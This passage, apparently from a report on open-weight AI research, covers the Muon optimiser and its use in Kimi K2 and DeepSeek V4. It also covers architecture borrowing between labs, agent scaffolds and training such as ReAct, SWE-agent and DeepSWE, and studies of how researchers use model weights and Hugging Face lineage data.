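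The other change concerned the size of the updates. In a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, a typical entry of *O* is 1/√max(*A*, *B*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix this is 1/64, so larger matrices get smaller updates. Moonshot multiplied *O* by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*), which makes the typical entry 0.2 whatever the shape, close to the size of AdamW's updates. The complete rule is

*W* ← *W* − η(0.2√max(*A*, *B*) · *O* + λ*W*)

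where λ sets the strength of weight decay. With this correction, developers can keep the learning rate and weight decay that they had tuned for AdamW.

To compare Muon with AdamW, Moonshot trained five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. It searched for the best AdamW settings and used them for Muon too. Muon reached AdamW's loss with about 52% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. The fitted curves suggest that this advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows, because AdamW's loss falls slightly faster (an exponent of 0.054, against 0.052 for Muon). If these trends held, the 52% would become about 57% at ten times the compute, but five models are too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

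Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It also trained the same model with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored 37.2% on the programming test HumanEval, against 29.3% for the AdamW version, and 19.8% on MATH, against 16.1%. The two scored almost the same on the MMLU exam, and the AdamW version scored higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks, at 45.3% against 43.2%.

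Existing weights were of little use in this work. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with both optimisers, Muon did slightly worse than AdamW on all four tests. Muon helped when developers used it from the start of pretraining, so someone with only a downloaded model could not have discovered its benefit. Moonshot made it easier for others to pretrain with Muon from scratch by publishing its training code. Large training runs spread each matrix over many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once, so the code gathers the pieces efficiently. PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build models, now includes Muon with a choice of Jordan's or Moonshot's scaling.

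*Kimi K2* (2025) reports another problem with Muon. In a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, attention scores soon exceeded 1,000. Scores that large usually make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. The problem occurred less often with AdamW.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, tracks the largest score *S* in each attention head (one of the attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). If *S* exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce the head's queries and keys by √γ each, where γ = 100/*S*. For example, if *S* reaches 400, γ is 0.25, so QK-Clip halves both sets of weights and the score falls to 100. Only a few heads had scores that grew out of control, so QK-Clip leaves the other heads unchanged.

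Moonshot combined the Muon optimiser with a limit on attention scores and called the result MuonClip. It used MuonClip to pretrain Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. The largest attention scores stayed at the limit of 100 early on, then fell on their own after about 30% of training. This is indirect evidence that the limit prevented a failure, because the run in which scores grew out of control without it used a much smaller model.

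The speedrun's entrants may not have run into this problem because they had been normalising queries and keys since October 2024, which keeps attention scores small. Moonshot could not do the same because K2 used a form of attention from DeepSeek that never computes the full keys when the model runs.

### Muon in the models of 2026

According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes use Muon as their main optimiser. They also use similar settings, with a weight decay of about 0.1 and a learning rate that falls to about a tenth of its peak.

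DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon, citing faster learning and better stability. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same weight decay as Moonshot's report and a similar rescaling of updates. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip, because V4's new attention design lets developers normalise queries and keys directly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with both Muon and QK-Clip. Its developers also changed how the chips share the work, so that one chip runs the Newton–Schulz iteration for each matrix instead of several chips repeating it.

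Developers are still changing Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies it separately to each attention head's query and key weights. The paper reports better results than with ordinary Muon and states that the benefit had been confirmed in Zhipu's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Muon may not suit every training run, even though large developers have adopted it. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to favourable circumstances. K2 consists mostly of small matrices, for which the Newton–Schulz iteration needs little compute, and the way Moonshot divided the model among its chips happened to spread Muon's work evenly. The software of the time also stored data in a layout that suited Muon, but later versions dropped that layout.

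### How large the gain is

A company that switches to Muon usually changes its data and architecture at the same time, so the quality of K2 or V4 is weak evidence about the optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimisers, including AdamW and Muon, in a controlled experiment. According to a summary with the same title in the newsletter arxiviq, the researchers trained models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with several amounts of data for each. They tuned every optimiser, including AdamW, in three phases by coordinate descent, which means varying one setting while holding the rest fixed, keeping the best value, and repeating with the next setting.

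After this tuning, most of the speed-ups inventors had reported were much smaller. Even the best alternatives to AdamW had only a modest advantage, which shrank as models grew and fell to a 1.1-times speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers often changes during training, so stopping a comparison early can favour the wrong one. They did not test larger models and left open whether the advantage would keep shrinking.

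On a $2 million pretraining run, a gain of 1.1 would save about $180,000, while Moonshot's 1.9 would save about $960,000. Careless tuning of AdamW does not obviously explain the difference, because Moonshot tuned its settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon. Other measurements fall in between. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 on mixture-of-experts models.

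*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimisers at much larger sizes than Wen and colleagues had reached, using two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, mostly in coding and common-sense reasoning. It also improved as the batch size grew, while AdamW did not. This is good evidence that the advantage holds at larger scale, but the paper compared benchmark scores and did not estimate how much compute Muon saves, so it does not show whether the true figure is nearer 1.1 or 1.9.

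Part of the disagreement may therefore come from batch size and architecture. Big batches let developers use more chips at once, which large companies need more than academics do. Moonshot also found that Muon's and AdamW's weights differed most in the part of the model that chooses experts, and suggested that mixture-of-experts models may benefit more from Muon. But the models behind Moonshot's own estimate of 1.9 had no experts, so this would not explain that number.

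Poor tuning also affects comparisons between versions of Muon. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant that scales weight decay during training. With shared settings, the variant appeared to cut compute by a factor of 1.52. When Xin tuned each version separately, the factor was 1.03. Xin's largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and the small remaining advantage grew with model size.

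### An architecture that passed from DeepSeek to Moonshot

Companies also adopt each other's model designs. Multi-head latent attention, the method that complicated K2's training, comes from DeepSeek. In ordinary attention, the model stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every head, which takes a lot of memory in long conversations. DeepSeek's method stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, shared by all the heads, and a small shared key that marks the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, this comes to 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for separate keys and values for its 128 heads.

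DeepSeek combined this with a mixture-of-experts layout that has many small experts. Each token goes through eight of them, chosen by the model, and one more that all tokens share. Moonshot first copied the design at small scale for Moonlight, which uses the architecture of a small test model that DeepSeek had described. That model's published scores also gave Moonshot an outside reference. *Kimi K2* then compares the full-size design with DeepSeek-V3:

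| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |

Moonshot kept the general plan but adjusted it after its own experiments. In small models, it varied the total number of experts while keeping the number active for each token fixed. A model with 16 times as many experts as it used for each token needed 1.39 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one with 48 times as many. K2 therefore uses the higher ratio, with 384 experts in total.

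Moonshot designed K2 for agents, which often work with long texts, so it halved the number of attention heads to reduce computation and accepted a slightly higher loss. In its tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2%. At K2's size, going from 64 heads to 128 would have increased the computation needed to run the model on 128,000-token texts by 83%.

Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* lists the same numbers of layers, experts and heads for the next generation of the model, with an added component for reading images.

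Moonshot trained K2 from scratch, so it did not need DeepSeek's weights, but DeepSeek's technical reports gave it a tested starting point and let it focus its experiments on a few changes. DeepSeek in turn later used Muon for V4 and cited Moonshot's report. Both companies could have made these discoveries alone, but each would have had to repeat the other's failed experiments.

### What fully open projects add

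Technical reports leave out too much for a reader to repeat the training or check how well a company tuned the baseline that its new method beat. Moonshot, for example, described K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens only in outline. Fully open projects publish enough for outsiders to repeat the training and check the baselines.

Wen and colleagues published their code and training-run records through Marin, an open project for developing language models. Their main finding, that tuning removes most of the reported speed-ups over AdamW, depends on how thoroughly they tuned AdamW. Anyone who doubts the result can check the settings they tried, or add better ones and rerun the comparison. The models' weights alone would not show whether AdamW was tuned well.

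EleutherAI's Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public data in the same order, so researchers can look up when a given passage appeared in training. The Pythia paper uses this to test whether models memorise passages from some stages of training more than others. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it continued with the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread almost evenly over the training run, so a developer could not protect sensitive text by placing it at the beginning or the end. The study depended on the published data order, because researchers with only a model's weights could show that it had memorised a passage but not when the passage appeared in training.

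FineWeb gives the speedrun a fixed dataset. Every entrant trains on the same stream of text, so improvements must come from the method or the program rather than from finding text that is easier to learn from. OLMo's public training data likewise gave researchers a control in the random-reward experiments.

The best evidence that the Muon optimiser works for models with a trillion parameters comes from Moonshot, because fully open projects are usually small. Outsiders cannot repeat Moonshot's training run.

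## Designing and training agents with open and closed models

Researchers can improve an agent by redesigning its scaffold, the program around the model, or by training the model to act. Designing a scaffold only requires sending text to a capable model and reading its replies, so researchers can use a closed model. Training requires access to the model's weights or to a closed developer's limited fine-tuning service. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed several of the best-known scaffolds on closed models, in part because open ones were not good enough. Academic groups and smaller companies also trained agents, mostly from open models such as Qwen.

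### Reasoning and acting in a loop

SWE-agent, OpenHands and many other agents run a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, which is ordinary text about what to do next, and then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before its next step. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text and so affects later actions.

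The Princeton and Google researchers taught the model this format by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find that area and then find its elevation. The actions are as follows:

1. `search[Colorado orogeny]` returns the start of a Wikipedia article about a period of mountain building, with no mention of an eastern sector.
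2. `lookup[eastern sector]` finds a later sentence in the article, which names the High Plains.
3. `search[High Plains]` returns a page about two different regions with that name.
4. `search[High Plains (United States)]` returns the elevation, about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` gives the answer and ends the loop.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly. The same agent without written reasoning got 25.7%, and a model that reasoned step by step without Wikipedia got 29.4%. Access to Wikipedia did not raise the score, but it changed the kinds of errors. In a sample of wrong answers, the model without Wikipedia had invented facts in 56% of cases and ReAct in none. ReAct more often reasoned badly or got stuck repeating the same step.

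Thoughts helped more in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average, while the best result without thoughts was 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks rather than to the thoughts. It reports that even replacing words with synonyms could affect the results.

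Yao and colleagues ran their main ReAct experiments on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that outsiders could not use. They repeated two of the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3, which did slightly better, and published their prompts and GPT-3 code. Other researchers could therefore test ReAct in 2022 by paying for access to a closed model.

### A library of skills in Minecraft

A scaffold can also let an agent accumulate skills while its weights stay the same. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out and checks the game state to see whether the program worked. If it did not, GPT-4 receives the error messages and tries again, for up to four rounds. The scaffold saves successful programs in a library and retrieves the five most relevant ones for each new task.

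In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. When the researchers gave it random tasks instead of letting it choose, it found 93% fewer. Its library also worked in the scaffold of AutoGPT, a popular earlier agent. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four of the twelve with it. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and eleven without it, and the library mainly made it faster.

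Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did. Wang and colleagues wrote that open-source models could not produce good enough code either. However, Voyager did rely on shared software, including MineDojo, an open-source framework for Minecraft agents.

### An interface designed for language models

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models need different software interfaces from people. They tested this on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. To solve each one, an agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

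SWE-agent uses ReAct's loop and changes what the model can do at each step:

- **Search** returns a short list of matches. If there are more than 50, it returns none and asks for a narrower query.
- **The file viewer** displays 100 numbered lines at a time.
- **The edit command** replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce certain errors.
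- **The history** keeps the last five observations in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line.

The Princeton group removed or changed these features one at a time on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier problems, using GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No syntax checker | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
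| No search commands | 15.7 |
| File viewer with 30 lines | 14.3 |
| File viewer with the whole file | 12.7 |
| Full history | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |

Showing search results one at a time, as tools for human programmers do, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to look at every match, which used up its budget. Without the search commands, it solved only seven fewer of the 300 problems, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

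The paper reports that SWE-agent's success rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than that of an agent with only the ordinary Linux command line. That comparison favours SWE-agent because only SWE-agent had a worked example in its prompt. Its interface raised the success rate by 7.0 points when both agents had an example and by 9.0 when neither did.

On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.5% with Claude 3 Opus. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that wrote its answer in a single pass. Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder but found their performance "subpar". Llama 3 could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few for many steps of work on a large project.

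The group published SWE-agent's code. Two months later, *OpenHands* (2024) introduced another open platform for software agents. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes how OpenHands records every action and observation, supplies ready-made tools, and lets a general agent pass part of a job to a specialist such as a web-browsing agent. Researchers soon used such records as training data.

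### Early work on training models to use tools

The first well-known tool-using model built on open weights appeared in the same month as LLaMA. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, although most of them worked at Meta, which had models of its own. They had GPT-J create its own training data:

1. Give GPT-J a few examples of tool calls and have it insert possible calls into ordinary text. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", it might ask a calculator for 400/1400 just before "29%".
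2. Run each call and insert the result, here 0.29.
3. Keep the call only if its result makes the following words easier to predict.
4. Fine-tune GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

For the third step, they compared two losses. *L*⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following tokens when it has seen the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of its errors when it has seen no call and when it has seen the call without the result. They kept the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least a threshold τ. Only the next five tokens count, and the first has a weight of one third. If the calculator's result raises the probability of the first token from 2% to 90% and changes nothing else, the loss falls by ⅓ × ln(0.90/0.02), or 1.27, which passes a threshold of 1. At that threshold, the filter kept 60,974 Wikipedia searches but only 994 calculator calls.

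Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on three tests of completing factual statements. In 98.1% of cases it used a question-answering tool, itself a language model trained to answer factual questions, so much of the knowledge came from the tool. Toolformer could make only one call per input, so it could not carry out a search like the one in the Colorado example.

Closed developers had already trained models to use tools. In 2021, OpenAI used human feedback to train WebGPT to browse the web. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. Before this training, the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with simpler prompts. Afterward, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that training helps, but only people with access to PaLM's weights could have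 done the experiment.

### Learning from recorded successes

To train a software agent in this way, researchers need programming tasks that an agent can attempt and a program can check. SWE-bench's training data contained finished solutions, but not the steps that led to them or a working copy of each project in which to run tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 2,438 tasks with working software and tests, taken from 11 Python projects that SWE-bench did not use. Building the tasks took about 200 hours of human work, and the researchers published the results.

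They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt tasks in OpenHands, kept 491 runs that passed the tests, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to imitate them. Earlier projects such as AgentTuning, which fine-tuned Llama 2 in 2023, had shown that a weaker model can improve by imitating a stronger one's recorded runs. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked.

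| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0 | 20.6 |

Scores rose steadily with the number of recorded runs. Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 mainly because they could not afford more.

Changing the scaffold raised the model's score more than training did. On SWE-bench Lite, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 3.0% of the problems in OpenHands, which lets the model plan its own work, and 19.0% in Moatless Tools, which takes it through fixed stages. Training the model raised its OpenHands score to 15.3%.

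The group had less success training models on their own successful runs. Adding 868 of these runs to the fine-tuned model's training data lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite from 15.3% to 8.7%. In Moatless Tools, training the 32-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs improved its score by less than one point. The research depended on released weights, but the useful training examples came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

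Recorded runs can also be used to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether an attempt has worked. Pan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen for this purpose on equal numbers of successful and failed runs. When the agent tried each problem 16 times and the verifier picked one attempt, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the problems, so a better verifier could have raised the score further.

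### Reinforcement learning in a working environment

An agent can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Search-R1 used this method in 2025 to train models that query a search engine while they reason. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (July 2025) presented a coding agent that the company and the Agentica team had trained from Qwen3-32B without using recorded runs from a closed model.

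The tasks came from *R2E-Gym* (2025), which states that earlier programming agents had all relied on proprietary models for want of datasets and open-weight models. Together AI used about 4,500 of its tasks and left out those from projects in SWE-bench Verified. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The system starts 512 separate copies of the software, for eight attempts at each of 64 tasks.
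2. In each copy, the agent runs commands, searches and edits files, and submits its work when it judges the task complete.
3. The system runs a selection of the project's tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise.
4. The system updates the model with a version of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, that ignores the text returned by tools, because the agent did not write it.

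The team adopted several corrections to GRPO from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. It also excluded attempts that ran out of time, steps or space, even if the code passed the tests. An agent may fix a bug by luck and then keep changing unrelated files, and rewarding that run would also reinforce the later mistakes.

Training took six days on 64 H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $18,000, excluding the cost of failed experiments and of the CPUs that ran the software. Over 200 training steps, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. It reached 59% when it made 16 attempts at each problem and a combination of verifiers and generated tests chose among them.

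Together AI compared the agent with other open-weight ones. One of them, SWE-agent-LM, came from SWE-smith, a project that makes training tasks by adding bugs to working code.

| Agent | Parameters | Scaffold | Solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 24 billion | OpenHands | 46.6 |
| DeepSWE agent | 32 billion | R2E-Gym | 42.2 |
| SWE-agent-LM | 32 billion | SWE-agent | 40.2 |
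| Skywork-SWE | 32 billion | OpenHands | 38.0 |
| OpenHands-LM | 32 billion | OpenHands | 37.2 |
| R2EGym-Agent | 32 billion | R2E-Gym | 34.4 |

All of these agents scored well above the 20.6% that Pan and colleagues had reported seven months earlier. Together AI's agent, which the company described as the best open-weight one, led only when allowed repeated attempts. On a single attempt, Mistral's smaller Devstral-Small did better. The agents used different scaffolds, so the table does not isolate the effect of training.

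The team also published what did not work. Reinforcement learning on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith brought little improvement, often because the model failed all its attempts at a task and so had nothing to learn from. A Qwen model first fine-tuned on Claude's recorded runs also did not improve in 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its tasks come from public projects, so a base model may have seen some of the solutions in pretraining, as Qwen2.5 apparently had with old mathematics tests. Excluding those projects from later training does not rule this out.

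### Open and closed models with the same scaffold

Scaffolds affect scores so much that a fair comparison must test every model with the same one. Vals AI, which tests language models, ran SWE-bench Verified with the command line as each model's only tool. Closed models did better than open ones, most clearly on tasks that take between 15 minutes and an hour. In February 2026, SWE-bench's own team tested current models with a similarly simple agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Even a common scaffold may favour models trained with that kind of tool.

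The best comparison from late 2026 uses DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. Epoch AI describes it as 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects and five languages. Its developer, Datacurve, wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to those projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. When the benchmark launched in May, VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model.

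By autumn, open models had reached about the same score. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives these results with a common scaffold:

| Model | Access | Tasks solved (%) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | | 74 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 70 | $13.41 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 69 | $3.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 69 | |

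A difference of one point is about one task out of 113, so Claude Fable 5 was not clearly better than the two open models. GLM-5.3 also cost 70% less per task. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored less than 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Open models had therefore become good enough for research on programming agents, but researchers working on scientific agents still had a strong reason to use closed ones.

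### How much open weights contributed to agents

Open weights contributed little to scaffolds. Yao, Wang and Yang and their colleagues could all have done their main experiments even if nobody had ever released a language model's weights. Two of the three groups also explained why open models were inadequate. The designers depended more on other shared artefacts. SWE-bench gave them a common test, published code let them build on one another's scaffolds, and open-source software projects supplied the tasks.

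The case is much stronger for training. Pan and colleagues could perhaps have fine-tuned a closed model through its developer's service, but Together AI had to control every step of a long reinforcement-learning run and modify the algorithm. Developers of closed models could do this work themselves, as Google and OpenAI had done in simpler settings. Open weights let other groups do it too, and publish their tasks, code and failures, which developers of closed models had less reason to share. This left later groups with less to build; Together AI, for example, took its model, tasks and much of its algorithm from earlier releases.

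Work in 2026 continued to draw on these releases. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents that both write code and operate a computer's graphical interface, cites SWE-agent for its interface and OpenCUA for its published demonstrations, data tools and trained models. Companies have also built businesses on open weights. Every model Thinking Machines offered in Tinker, its fine-tuning service, had open weights (Hugging Face, 2026).

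The division between scaffold design and training may not last. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that interfaces like SWE-agent's are a temporary fix for software designed for people, and that developers should redesign the software itself for agents. Scaffold design may also become part of training. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists Ornith-1.0, an open-weight programming model from June 2026 whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve the scaffold and the solutions together. Developing scaffolds this way requires access to a model's weights, which the designers of ReAct, Voyager and SWE-agent did not need.

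## What papers and model repositories record

QLoRA, Muon and SWE-agent are well known because they succeeded, so their histories may not be typical of how people use open models. Research papers and model repositories cover far more projects, most of them obscure. Counting these projects gives a better picture of ordinary use, but rarely shows which ones produced a better method.

### Papers that needed the weights

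CSET's list of eight uses of language models, five of which require the weights, comes from a review of papers published between 2019 and 2024. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, describe how they chose the papers:

1. They picked eight families of open models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen1.5. Most of these met thresholds for downloads and for appearances on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The two Qwen families each missed one threshold, but the researchers wanted more Chinese models.
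2. They searched a database of more than 260 million articles for papers that named one of the families in the title or abstract and had at least two citations.
3. For each family, they took the 100 most cited papers, or all of them if there were fewer.
4. They discarded papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it. For the rest, they recorded each use of the model, with a quotation from the paper as evidence.

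They reviewed 557 papers this way (516 without duplicates) and found that 258 (242 without duplicates) needed the weights. Many of these papers used a model in more than one way.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67 | Training open models on chemistry problems |
| Examining internals | 27 | Tracing how a model's layers build up a prediction |
| Compression | 27 | Shrinking a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion |
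| Other modification | 16 | Editing layers to make a model harder to misuse |
| Continued pretraining | 8 | Training Llama 2 on medical articles |
| Combining models | 8 | Joining an image model to a language model to write chest X-ray reports |
| Testing hardware | 1 | Running a version of Llama 3 on a phone |

Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data. Other papers introduced methods that spread widely. Prefix-tuning, which Stanford researchers tested on GPT-2 in 2021, adapts a model while leaving most of its weights unchanged. The paper has more than 4,000 citations. According to the study, the inventors of SimPO could not have tried their method through a closed model's API.

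The total may include some papers whose work didn't require released weights. For example, Miller and colleagues count FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, as a modification of GPT-2. But its inventors tested it by training GPT-2 from scratch, which required the model's published design but not its weights. At least seven other papers in the sample used FlashAttention.

For comparison, the researchers reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting them, and none fine-tuned them. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, which was enough for some experiments. In one, researchers trained GPT-3 and the first LLaMA on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither model could then infer that B is A. The training set had only 3,600 examples, well within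 OpenAI's limit.

Miller and colleagues deliberately excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so the 67% is a share of papers that needed access to a model's weights. This makes the difference between open and closed models look larger than it is.

Searching titles and abstracts introduces another bias, although Miller and colleagues see no reason to think that papers that leave out the model's name use models differently. A paper on compressing Llama 3 will probably name the model in its title, but a paper on a general method may not name any model. The abstract of the DPO paper, for example, names none, so the search would have missed one of the most influential methods that researchers tested on open weights.

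The limit of 100 papers per family also distorts the percentages. The sample includes about 9% of the 1,163 eligible papers for GPT-2 but all 11 for Phi-3. Ranking by citations favours older work. Because the researchers chose popular, high-scoring models, they left out Pythia and OLMo, which people often use for their public data and checkpoints. The sample also ends before DeepSeek-R1, so it contains none of the replications that followed.

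Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%. This fits the idea that open weights help groups that cannot afford pretraining, but academics also publish more than companies do, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

### Deeper access without released weights

Whether an experiment needs weights depends partly on what closed developers allow. In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers upload up to 512 MB of examples, choose one of three training methods, including DPO, and adjust a few settings. It showed the model's loss and accuracy during training but nothing about its internals. OpenAI did not yet offer DPO when Miller and colleagues reviewed the papers, so their study lists it as a use that needs weights.

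One objection to the argument for open release is that researchers could do most of the same work without published weights if closed developers gave outsiders enough control. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) examines such alternatives. Under structured access, a developer keeps the weights on its own machines but lets approved researchers run custom training or inspect the model's internals. The developer can then withdraw access from someone who misuses it, which is impossible once the weights are published.

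Miller and colleagues agree that deeper access would make closed models more useful for research, but they doubt that companies will provide it. Deeper access lets outsiders learn more about how a model works, and companies want to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. Researchers would also depend on the company's decisions. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning service twice during the study, most recently cutting the upload limit from 1 GB to 512 MB. When a developer retires a closed model, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it.

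Companies might refuse for these reasons, but the reasons could weaken, and OpenAI did add DPO. A more lasting difficulty is that researchers build on one another's altered models. The Zephyr team could give its model to anyone who wanted to test or improve it, but a model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service stays with OpenAI. Some experiments also need a copy of the weights on particular hardware, such as a phone. Structured access could replace open weights for examining a model or trying a new training loss, but it would be a poor substitute where progress depends on passing models between groups.

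### Building family trees from metadata

Few of the people who alter models write papers about them, but many upload their models to Hugging Face. Each model's page there has metadata labels for its licence, languages and task, and often for the model it came from. A label that starts with `base_model:finetune:` gives the name of the parent model that someone fine-tuned. Other labels mark adapters, quantised copies and merges. Researchers use these labels to link each model to its parent in a family tree.

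Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, is the parent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba fine-tuned from it. A user called bartowski then quantised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a third generation. Merged models have two or more parents, so including them turns the family tree into a network.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, applied this method to 1.86 million models. One of their smaller trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite's 18 direct descendants were five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised ones. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

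Most fine-tuning starts from an original model, or at least from one with no recorded parent. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and in 40,922 of them (21%), the parent was itself a recorded fine-tune. A few lines of descent, however, reached nearly 40 generations.

The researchers also measured how similar related models' metadata is. They turned each model's metadata into a list of term frequencies, gave rare terms more weight, and compared the lists. Models from the same tree were more alike than random pairs, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If people changed the metadata at random, the siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled the parent, because they would differ by both sets of changes. People who fine-tune the same model therefore tend to change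 its metadata in the same directions.

Derivative models list fewer languages than their parents, and often only English. The licence changes in 15% of parent-derivative pairs, usually from restrictive to more permissive. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement.

This evidence comes from descriptions of models, and two models with the same labels may behave quite differently. Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the page for the user. About 30% of derivatives have a model card (the page's main documentation) with a notice that it was automatically generated. A parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. Documentation matters for algorithmic progress because others can learn little from a good model if its maker does not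 explain how they trained it.

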